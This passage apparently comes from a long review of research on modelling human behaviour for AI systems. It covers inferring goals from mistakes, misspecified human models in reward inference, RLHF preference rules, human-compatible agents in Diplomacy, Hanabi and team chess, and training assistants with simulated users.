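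Each judgement also covered only a single reply. Many of the differences that Zhou's team found appear only over a whole conversation, such as how much customers reveal at the start and what they do when the agent gets something wrong. A simulator could therefore write convincing replies throughout a conversation and still be unusually easy to deal with as a customer.

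## Can a person's goals be told apart from their mistakes?

A simulated customer only has to behave like a real one. If real customers often book the more expensive of two flights, a good simulator does the same, whether the customers want the extra legroom or have misread the price. An assistant that books flights for people has to know the reason, because it should respect a preference for legroom but point out a misread price.

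Only some of the positions described so far try to separate a person's goals from their mistakes. An equilibrium agent in a zero-sum game doesn't need to, and neither does a negotiating program like SIGAL, which predicts whether people will accept an offer, or a network like Centaur, which predicts their next choice. Softmax choice and resource rationality do, because they explain behaviour as the pursuit of a goal under some limit. If the explanation is right, an assistant can work out the goal and pursue it without that limit. Inferring goals from actions is called inverse reinforcement learning, and computer scientists disagree about how well it can work for people who make mistakes.

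### Several explanations for one choice

Suppose a person picks option A over option B three times in four. Under softmax choice, the precision $\lambda$ and the difference in utility must satisfy

$$\lambda\,(u_A-u_B)=\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}=\ln 3\approx 1.10$$

Only the product matters, so very different people fit equally well. The last column of the table gives the person's average gain per choice if an assistant made sure they always got A.

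| Explanation | λ | Utility of A minus B | Gain from always getting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for A, many errors | 0.1 | 11 | 2.75 |
| Weak preference for A, few errors | 10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Preference for B, reliably choosing worse | −1 | −1.1 | −0.27 |

If the person loses 1 point for using the assistant's help, the help is worth having only in the first row, and in the last row it does harm. Watching another thousand choices would make the 75 percent figure more accurate but would not give evidence for one row over another.

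Decisions that play out over time add another ambiguity. A driver may avoid a road because they dislike it or because they wrongly expect traffic there. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such explanations are easier to tell apart if the goal is known. A tennis player serving wants to win the game, so researchers can treat a win as worth 1 and a loss as worth 0, and infer the player's beliefs from their choice of serves. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues' assistant could estimate how forgetful its users were because their search target in the maze was also known.

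### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in its most general form. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which contains the person's goals, and a "planner" $p$, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An explanation of the behaviour $\pi$ is any pair for which

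$$p(R)=\pi$$

For every behaviour $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. The result holds even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation cannot help.

This alone need not worry anybody, because contrived theories can fit any data and scientists normally prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that simplicity fails here too. They consider three absurd explanations that fit any person perfectly:

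- The person has no goals and acts by reflex.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes someone's true goals and biases also describes their behaviour, because running the planner on the goals produces that behaviour. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. A few extra lines turn that shortest program into any of the three absurd explanations, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

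The true explanation is probably a good deal longer. It would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for something, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part without proving it. They do not need it for their most troubling result, which is that simplicity cannot even tell a goal from its opposite. Put a minus sign in front of the true goals and another in front of the planner, and the behaviour stays the same while the program barely grows. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language. One could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but only by building the answer in.)

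Two accounts of a person's preferences can make identical predictions and yet imply opposite actions for an assistant. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, notes that in physics, by contrast, it makes no practical difference which of two theories a physicist uses if both will always make the same predictions.

People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these "normative assumptions" do not come from observation alone. An inference program would need some of them built in. The result rules out a program that learns human goals from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone, but not one that starts from modest assumptions about people.

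One of their examples suggests another possible source of evidence. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her cards are excellent, but Bob is betting as if his were better, and she calls his bet. She wants the money if she judged by her cards and expected to win, but she may want to flatter Bob if she judged by his confidence and expected to lose. The call alone doesn't show which goal she has, but someone who could see how she estimated her chances would know. With a human Alice, that would require knowing what the signals in her brain mean.

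### What an observer could assume

Asking people what they want doesn't get around the theorem, because an answer is behaviour too. The assistant still has to assume that the person is honest and knows the answer. This assumption is mild for a question about a window seat, but stronger for questions about a person's values, where, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, answers can change with the order of the questions.

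Another option is to assume a particular bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An assistant that knows people underestimate how long work takes will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. An assistant that instead assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

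Resource rationality offers the more systematic assumption that people's apparent mistakes result from making the best use of limited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could in theory provide a starting point, but it is hard to apply in practice. If the standard is what evolution optimised for, the assumption also requires human goals to be roughly the same as that, which they are not.

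In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) have the analyst choose explicitly which parts of the model to impose and which to learn from data. A hospital could stipulate that doctors ought to find a disease with as few tests as possible, and then estimate how optimistic their beliefs are or how flexibly they decide. These estimates describe the doctors relative to that standard, so if the doctors in fact care about something else, such as sparing patients a painful test, that concern will show up as a bias.

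Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from many tasks instead of assuming them. They supposed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This alone does not rule out the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they trained a neural network to plan optimally, then adjusted it to fit the person.

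The tests used simulated people who walked around small grids with rewards and penalties. Some planned well, and others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or were over- or underconfident. Each type came in two versions, with and without softmax errors. The table shows the reward an agent could earn by pursuing the goals it had inferred, as a share of the maximum possible reward, averaged over the six types.

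| Observer's method | People without random errors | People with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Assume softmax errors | 75% | 85% |
| Learn biases, some goals known | 87% | 92% |
| Learn biases, assume near-optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Assume near-optimal, exact planner | 96% | 48% |

The first four methods used a neural network to represent the person's planning, which introduced errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that these errors outweigh the benefit of learning the biases. This is true for people without random errors, for whom the exact planner did best even though it ignored their biases. But the exact planner did very badly with several of the people who made random errors, and it averaged 72 percent over all twelve kinds of people, compared with 90 percent for learning with some known goals. Without the initial training on optimal behaviour or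 any known goals, the average for learning fell to 3 percent or less, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

### Testing people instead of watching them

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person who chooses repeatedly among slot machines while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose two machines pay out 60 and 20 percent of the time, and the person mistakes half of their losses for wins. The machines will seem to pay out 80 and 60 percent of the time. The person's choices then follow exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased person whose machines really do pay 80 and 60 percent. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of watching can distinguish the two. (The observer does not know the true payout rates. One who did would have a better chance.)

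Confirmation bias is different because its strength depends on what the person already believes. People who are confident in a machine dismiss its failures, so they stay confident and can get stuck on an inferior machine forever. An observer can test for this by making the machine fail several times in a row, since an unbiased person will give up on it while a biased one keeps playing. If the person starts out confident enough, the observer can identify the bias as accurately as they want by making the run of failures long enough.

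The same test can fail to reveal a fixed bias. For example, people who overlook some of their wins but never mistake a loss for a win react to a forced loss the same way as people without this bias. And few users would want an assistant that makes things go wrong on purpose to see how they react.

### What a wrong model costs

Mistakes can also reveal goals. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver with four possible sets of preferences. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, they merged between two other cars whatever their preferences were, so an observer learned almost nothing (0.004 nats, out of a possible ln 4 ≈ 1.39). When the driver planned only three steps ahead, they left the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed. The observer then gained 0.696 nats, about as much as from ruling out two of the four possibilities.

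Random errors can help in the same way. If a person picks A 75 percent of the time, an observer who knows their precision can work out how strongly they prefer it, whereas always picking A would show only that they prefer it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who are still learning a task. If the observer knows just that their choices approach the best ones over time, it can infer only their favourite action in each situation. It can estimate the rest of their preferences by assuming softmax errors, but, as the paper notes, a perfect softmax chooser would need to know the exact value of every action, which people with limited computation do not.

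The observer benefits only if it has the right model. When Chan's observer assumed softmax errors in people who had some other bias, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they never notice a larger one further away. An observer that assumes they considered both concludes that they value the small reward nearly as much. But in many cases, knowing the type of bias without its exact strength was enough to do better than the softmax assumption. All of the people in this study were simulated.

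Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine how much a small error in the model of a person can distort the goals inferred from it. For any model and any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose goals the observer gets badly wrong. This person departs from the model only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. Real people have no reason to be biased in exactly those actions, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

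Their good news is a limit on the error under a condition that excludes such constructions:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert^{2}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*}\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

$\theta^{*}$ is the person's true goals and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predicted probabilities $\tilde\pi$ are from the person's real ones $\pi^{*}$, and $c$ is a positive constant that comes from the condition. Roughly, the condition is that as a goal becomes more important, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. If it holds, halving $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ halves the upper bound on the squared error in the inferred goals.

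The limit can be too high to be much use in practice. Suppose a person values a reward one step later at 90 percent of its present value, but the observer assumes 95 percent. With four actions and rewards of at most 1, Hong's formula for short-sightedness gives a limit of 80 on the model error. By comparison, predicting that a person chooses evenly between two options, when they choose one of them 75 percent of the time, gives an error of only 0.13.

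The experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a model to imitate their play and treated it as the true model of the person. As they moved the observer's model from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the observer's estimate of where the person was trying to land improved steadily. But the observer had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. Hong and colleagues also assume throughout their analysis that the data are sufficient to identify the goal, so they do not address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

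In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) allow any goal and analyse the worst case. Their analysis implies that one common error, assuming the wrong precision in softmax choice, is fairly harmless. An observer who assumes a $\lambda$ of 10 when the truth is 1 will infer preferences a tenth as strong as the person's real ones, but will still rank every plan correctly.

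Errors about how people value the future are more dangerous. Suppose a purchase brings a benefit worth 900 points now and a bill worth 1,000 points next year. A person who values next year's points at 90 percent of today's is indifferent to it. An observer who assumes 91 percent would count the purchase as a loss of 10 points, and would have to misjudge the benefit or the bill to explain the indifference. If both amounts were a hundred times larger, the same one-point error in the percentage would make the misjudgement a hundred times larger too. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer using the standard models is not guaranteed to infer the right goals if they are wrong about this rate, or about what the person expects their actions to lead to. For errors about expectations, they also measure how far the inferred goals are from the true ones, on a scale from 0, when both rank all plans the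 same way, to 1, when they are opposites. However small the error about expectations, no limit below 0.5 can be guaranteed.

Hong's experiments included both kinds of error, and the inferred goals got worse only gradually. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's results, because Hong's observer had one number to learn, while Skalse and Abate include goals made up of huge amounts that nearly cancel out. Skalse and Abate also show that slight deviations in behaviour can ruin the inference, but this result depends on goals that leave a person hardly caring about anything, which they suggest excluding. An approximate model of a person may therefore be good enough when the observer already knows roughly what the person could want, but there is no guarantee of this if the observer has to consider every possible goal.

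### Training people to fit the model

Chan and colleagues thought it was probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them act rationally. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, nevertheless tried to bring people closer to the model of human judgement that an algorithm assumes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models and other agents. People compare two examples of behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward function from their judgements, which it can only do by assuming how people judge.

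In the experiments, people compared short clips of a vehicle driving around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for every move and gained points for collecting coins and, above all, for reaching its destination. The most common assumption in RLHF, the sum rule, is that people add up the points within each clip. Another assumption, the regret rule, is that they judge how far each move fell short of the best one available. A clip in which the vehicle collects coins while driving away from its destination can win under the sum rule but lose under the regret rule.

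The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other in three ways. They showed people each clip's score under the rule, taught them to calculate it, or changed only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the sum rule and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the regret rule. They also taught some people the rule in one game and tested them in another. The last column shows whether the algorithm tended to learn a better reward function from these people than from a control group.

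| Method | Rule | People (method, control) | Closer to the rule? | Better reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | Sum | 39, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Score displayed | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Sum | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training in another game | Sum | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
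| Training in another game | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Sum | 9, 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the score works only in an experiment, because it requires knowing the reward function the algorithm is meant to find. Training had clear effects within one game, but people trained in the sum rule gave the algorithm worse data than untrained people, even though they followed the rule more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the sum rule itself, which can leave the reward function ambiguous. They suspect that regret training failed to carry over to a new game because calculating regret tired people. People also tended to judge by regret without any training, which left less room for improvement.

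Asking a new question takes much less effort than training people, but its effects were small and hard to control. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question designed to promote a third rule significantly moved people towards the regret rule instead.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express their goals. They cannot confirm this from their experiments, because they gave every participant the goal in advance by teaching them how the game was scored. People who judge a chatbot's answers bring their own goals, and training them to judge in a certain way might change those goals as well as how they express them.

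The method also adapts people to the algorithm. If the algorithm's rule leaves out something people care about, those who have learned to follow the rule will stop reporting it, and the data will look cleaner than before. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Judgements made under the sum rule show that winning is better than losing, while those made under the regret rule show that buying the ticket was a bad idea. An algorithm given only one kind of judgement misses what the other shows, so they suggest collecting both.

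## Do better models of people make better partners and opponents?

An assistant that books flights has to find out what a person wants, but the rules of most games specify the players' goals, so designers can concentrate on predicting what people will do. They often assume that an agent does better with people when it predicts them more accurately, and that it should play the best response to its predictions instead of acting like a person. Experiments mostly support the first assumption. Playing the best response has been less reliable, because a small error in the predictions can lead to a bad choice.

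### Copying people or outplaying them

*Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) tested both assumptions with a version of Colored Trails, the board game that Kraus and her collaborators also used. Two proposers each offer to exchange chips with the same responder, who can accept one offer or neither. Each proposer sees the responder's chips but not the rival's. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, each leftover chip is worth 10, and a player who falls short loses 25 points for every remaining square. A greedy offer earns the proposer more if the responder accepts it, but the responder may prefer the rival's offer.

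The researchers recorded 69 people playing the game and fitted three models of a human proposer, all with softmax errors. The simplest uses only the two players' payoffs from each offer. The second adds an estimate of how likely the responder is to accept, and the third also includes a prediction of the rival's offer. In games held out for testing, the three models assigned typical probabilities of 5.0, 5.8 and 6.4 percent to the offers people made, compared with 2.4 percent for random guessing. Adding another level of reasoning about the rival did not improve the predictions further.

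Ficici and Pfeffer built two agents from each model. The emulator makes the offer that a person would most likely make, according to the model. The best-response agent uses the model to predict the rival's offer and a separate model of the responder to predict which offer the responder will accept. It then chooses the offer with the highest expected gain for itself.

The agents then played with 59 new people from 45 starting positions, which the researchers had picked because the agents would behave differently in them. People played the responder and the rival, and in one game from each position a person also took the agent's place. The table shows totals over the 45 positions. (The numbers of accepted offers are averages, because players who made the same offer sometimes got different answers.)

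| Proposer | Offers accepted | Proposer's gain | Responder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 24.9 | 1,693 | 1,851 |
| Emulator, simplest model | 7.4 | 574 | 163 |
| Emulator, model that considers the responder | 19.8 | 1,325 | 1,418 |
| Emulator, model that considers responder and rival | 25.9 | 1,739 | 1,870 |
| Best response, simplest model of the rival | 14.0 | 1,427 | 527 |
| Best response, rival considers the responder | 15.2 | 1,575 | 572 |
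| Best response, rival considers both other players | 15.2 | 1,531 | 498 |

Emulators did much better when their models predicted people more accurately. The emulator with the simplest model typically offered the responder about 50 points less than a human proposer would have, and people rejected most of its offers. The best emulator earned three times as much and slightly outscored the human proposers. The best-response agents depended less on their model of the rival, and the most accurate model gave them no advantage over the next best.

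Surprisingly, the best emulator beat every best-response agent. It used the same predictions of the rival and the responder as the best-response agent that earned 1,575 points, and differed only in its objective, which came from human data and gave some weight to the responder's gain. The best-response agent maximised only its own gain, so it should have earned more than the emulator if the predictions had been right.

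The error was in the model of the responder, which the researchers had fitted to the first group of participants. It overestimated how often the second group would accept a greedy offer. The selfish agent averaged about 103 points from each accepted offer, and the emulator about 67. At those averages, greedy offers earn more points if people accept more than 37 percent of them, but people accepted only 34 percent.

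A best-response agent is especially vulnerable to this kind of error. It compares dozens of possible offers and picks the one with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick offers the model overrates. The emulator used the same faulty model, but it preferred offers that also benefited the responder, so it avoided the greediest ones. Ficici and Pfeffer conclude that copying people may be safer when an agent will meet a new group.

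The evidence for this is thin, however. Two more acceptances would have put the selfish agent ahead, and the paper reports no significance test for the totals. SIGAL, which worked in much the same way, clearly outscored people in the revelation games. The difference in the responder's gain is larger and more convincing, since responders gained more than three times as much with the best emulator. A designer who cares about both sides of a negotiation would have good reason to choose that emulator.

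### Diplomacy and the limits of self-play

Programs that imitate people have more trouble matching their playing strength in games that need long-range planning. One example is Maia, a family of chess programs trained to imitate online players of different strengths. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, note that the weakest version seems to play better than the people it imitates, since their individual mistakes average out. But the version trained on much stronger players falls hundreds of rating points short of them. A program that only predicts the next move misses some of the calculation that strong players do.

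Self-play can supply the planning, but it may produce conventions that people do not share. A good test is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe and a player who holds 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need allies even though only one of them can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

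Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. On each turn, DORA proposes promising actions for every player, computes an approximate equilibrium over those actions, and uses the result to improve its estimates of how good each position is. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where the minimax guarantee applies.

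In seven-player Diplomacy, how well an agent did depended on the other players. One agent trained on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, which was trained by self-play, but one copy of DORA also did badly against six agents trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues take this as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria, just as people in a corridor can all keep left or all keep right. Self-play had not caused this problem for Pluribus in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate.

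### Staying close to human play

Jacob and colleagues combined planning with imitation in an algorithm called piKL. It gives each player $i$ the modified payoff

$$\tilde u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\Vert\,\tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected reward, $\pi_i$ is the player's strategy, $\pi_{-i}$ is everyone else's, and $\tau_i$ is an imitation model of human play. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the strategy is from the imitation model, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for that distance. For a given prediction of the other players, the best strategy chooses each action $a$ with a probability proportional to

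$$\tau_i(a)\,e^{u_i(a)/\lambda}$$

This is softmax choice with a precision of $1/\lambda$, except that each action is also weighted by how often people choose it. If people chose all actions equally often, it would be ordinary softmax choice, and players who all followed it would be in a quantal response equilibrium.

Suppose people choose action A 79.9 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 0.1 percent, while the agent estimates that A is worth 0 points, B 1 point and C 1.1 points. The table shows how often piKL would choose each action.

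| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 22% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 59% | 40% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 98.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

With a high $\lambda$, the agent imitates people, including their mistakes. With a very low $\lambda$, it takes the action with the highest estimated value, even if people would find it strange. With an intermediate $\lambda$, it avoids the common mistake A but still prefers B, a familiar action, to C, which is only slightly better and almost never played by people. This preference makes sense if the estimate for C assumes that the other players will understand the move.

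The algorithm finds its strategy by simulating many rounds of choices by all the players. Jacob and colleagues prove that it is a "no-regret" algorithm. A player's regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned, measured in the modified payoff (reward minus the penalty). Whatever the other players do, total regret after $T$ rounds grows no faster than the logarithm of $T$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In two-player zero-sum games, the resulting strategies also come close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, with an error proportional to $\lambda$.

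Planning close to human play often made the agents both stronger and more human. In chess, adding a search with a similar penalty for departing from human play raised the strongest Maia model's accuracy in predicting human moves from 53.2 to 54.3 percent. In both chess and Go, the search with suitable settings won more than 85 percent of games against the imitation model alone. In Diplomacy, piKL with $\lambda=0.1$ predicted human orders about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of it. With $\lambda=0.001$, piKL scored slightly higher and predicted people better than a search with no penalty. DORA's favourite orders matched the human ones only 29.1 percent of the time.

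### The Diplodocus tournament

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then used piKL in self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. During planning, each simulated player draws its own $\lambda$ from a range of values, so some play much like the imitation model and others mainly pursue reward. Diplodocus itself plays with a low $\lambda$, so it comes close to a best response to a population that includes competent players as well as plain imitations of people.

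The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to play the best response to the imitation model, also played for comparison. Each program played 50 games. The ranking covers the 43 people and programs that played at least five games, and uses Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength. An average player would score 14.3 percent.

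| Agent | Rank | Average score with people | Average score with other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 13% ± 1 |

The margins are one standard error. Both versions of Diplodocus did much better than DORA, so using human data clearly helped. DORA was still close to an average player, which is better than its rank suggests. Diplodocus's lead over BRBot is too small to be conclusive in the games with people, as the researchers acknowledge, but it is large in the games with other programs. Three expert players examined the games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

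Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot suffered because the imitation model blunders more often than people do. An agent trained to beat that model learns to exploit blunders that people will not make, much as the selfish proposer in Colored Trails relied on people accepting greedy offers. Diplodocus reduced the problem by modelling other players as planning too, to some extent.

Later in 2022, Meta's researchers moved on to the full game, in which players negotiate between turns. Their agent, Cicero, combined strategic planning with a language model so it could propose plans to people and discuss them.

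### Partners people can follow

In a cooperative game, the person also has to predict the agent. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours or numbers and try to play the cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. Players often use a hint to convey more than its literal content, so partners need to interpret hints in the same way.

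In Hanabi, self-play agents can develop private meanings for hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues cite earlier results in which one agent averaged 24.0 points with copies of itself but only 9.2 with people. Other-Play, an agent trained to avoid private conventions, averaged 24.1 with copies and 15.8 with people, though in a small test. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that two people playing together on a popular website average 17.

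Siu and colleagues asked 29 people to play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Participants did not know which partner they had. Scores did not differ significantly between the two partners (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and felt that it understood them better.

The 19 more experienced players judged Other-Play much more harshly than the beginners did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. One experienced player scored 57 points over three games with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot, but still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Another participant complained about how Other-Play responded to hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Other-Play is designed for partners trained the same way, whereas human players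 usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss what went wrong afterwards.

A sample of 29 is small, but a larger study also found that a good score is not enough to make people like a partner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested Hanabi agents with 241 people. The team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than measures such as how varied the agent's actions were and how well it played with other programs. A designer who judges partners only by score could therefore choose one that people would rather not use.

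### Chess engines with weak partners

An agent can also be too strong for its partner. A chess engine may enter a position that is winning only if its weaker partner then finds a series of difficult moves. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with two forms of team chess. In tag-team chess, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak member of the team makes it, and the two cannot consult. In "hand and brain", the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player decides which one to move and where.

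The weak players were copies of Maia trained on games by people in roughly the bottom fifth of an online site. One team's strong player was Leela, a superhuman engine trained by self-play. The other team's was one of three engines designed to take weak players into account. Tree searches ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations. Expector chooses the move with the best average result over the next two moves, given who might make them. Attuned is Leela with further training in team games.

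All three engines beat Leela in both forms of team chess. Expector did best in tag-team chess, with 66.5 percent of the points, and Tree did best in hand and brain, with about 60 percent. In ordinary chess against Leela, Expector scored only 14 percent and Tree 0.5 percent. Weakness alone was no advantage, since a team with Maia in both roles lost to Leela's team.

The researchers traced the gain in tag-team chess to individual moves by measuring how much each one reduced the team's chance of winning, as estimated by a strong engine. Expector's moves reduced it by an average of 1.37 percentage points, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. But Expector's weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's. Some of this difference came from positions that were easier for the partner, and some from traps that the weak player on the other team fell into.

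Expector, a best-response agent, succeeded with a nearly perfect model of its partner, because the partner was the same program that Expector used to predict it. Hamade and colleagues also tested Expector with 23 partners that each imitated a particular person, while it still used the general Maia model nearest to that person's rating. Its median score fell from 66.5 to 53.3 percent, though it still beat Leela significantly when paired with 18 of the 23. Some of the fall may be due to the partners' greater skill, because stronger players need less help.

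The advantage disappeared with a partner of a different style. The researchers weakened Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, until it was about as strong as the weak Maia. Engines designed for Maia lost to Leela when paired with the weakened Stockfish, and engines designed for the weakened Stockfish lost when paired with Maia. The engines therefore had to suit the kind of mistakes their partner made, not just its strength.

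Overestimating a partner's strength did less harm than underestimating it. Engines designed for a stronger Maia still worked well with the weak one, but engines designed for the weak one did not always work with the stronger one. Hamade and colleagues suspect that the engines designed for weak players took more risks to set traps, which better players avoided.

No people played in these experiments, but the chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has described doing something similar. When he is the "brain" for a weaker player, he often passes over the best move for one that suits his partner.

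### Assistants trained with simulated users

Developers now train some language-model assistants on conversations with simulated users. The simulator determines which situations the assistant learns from, so an error in the simulator can affect everything the assistant learns. Most developers prompt a chatbot to play the user, but these simulators are more cooperative than real people.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained every assistant from the same 3-billion-parameter language model with the same algorithm, and two other language models scored the assistant in each conversation. Only the simulated user differed. One was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a person with a particular goal. Another was the same model after further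 training on what real users had written in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with chatbots.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. For at least five turns, participants saw replies from two of the assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from there.

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% confidence interval |
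|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing chatbot, against the original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the simulator based on real users, against the original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the simulator based on real users, against trained with the role-playing chatbot | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training the assistant with the role-playing chatbot had no detectable benefit for people, while training it with the more realistic simulator had a modest but clear one. A developer who tested each assistant only with its own training partner would have missed this difference. The assistant trained with the chatbot improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the chatbot played the user, but scored only 72.9 when the simulator did. The assistant trained with the simulator scored 88.7 with the chatbot and 82.5 with the simulator.

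Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-playing chatbot more realistic. They compared the resulting assistants on WildBench, where language models judge an assistant's next reply in each of 1,024 real conversations. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original assistant.

| Simulated user during training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Role-playing chatbot | 55.4% |
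| Role-playing chatbot with a real person's opening message | 59.9% |
| Role-playing chatbot with a randomly chosen personality | 61.3% |
| Simulator trained on real users' messages | 68.4% |

The opening messages and personalities helped, but less than training on real messages did. This test may somewhat favour the simulator trained on WildChat, because WildBench consists of other conversations from the same source. The study with people does not have that problem, but it included only the plainest role-playing chatbot, so the benefit of the improved versions to real users is unknown.

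Using a larger and newer model for the role-playing chatbot made no significant difference. Increasing the size of the simulator based on real users from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate over the original from 67.9 to 75.0 percent. Suh and colleagues suggest that a more capable chatbot writes more fluently without behaving more like a person, whereas a larger model trained on human messages learns to imitate them more accurately.

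Realism also mattered more in writing tasks than in mathematics and coding. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the realistic simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the judges' criteria in creative writing than the one trained with the role-playing chatbot, and 10.2 points more in editing. In mathematics and coding the difference was not significant. What the user wants and how they react to a draft matter more for writing a good story than for solving a mathematics problem, which depends mainly on the assistant's ability.

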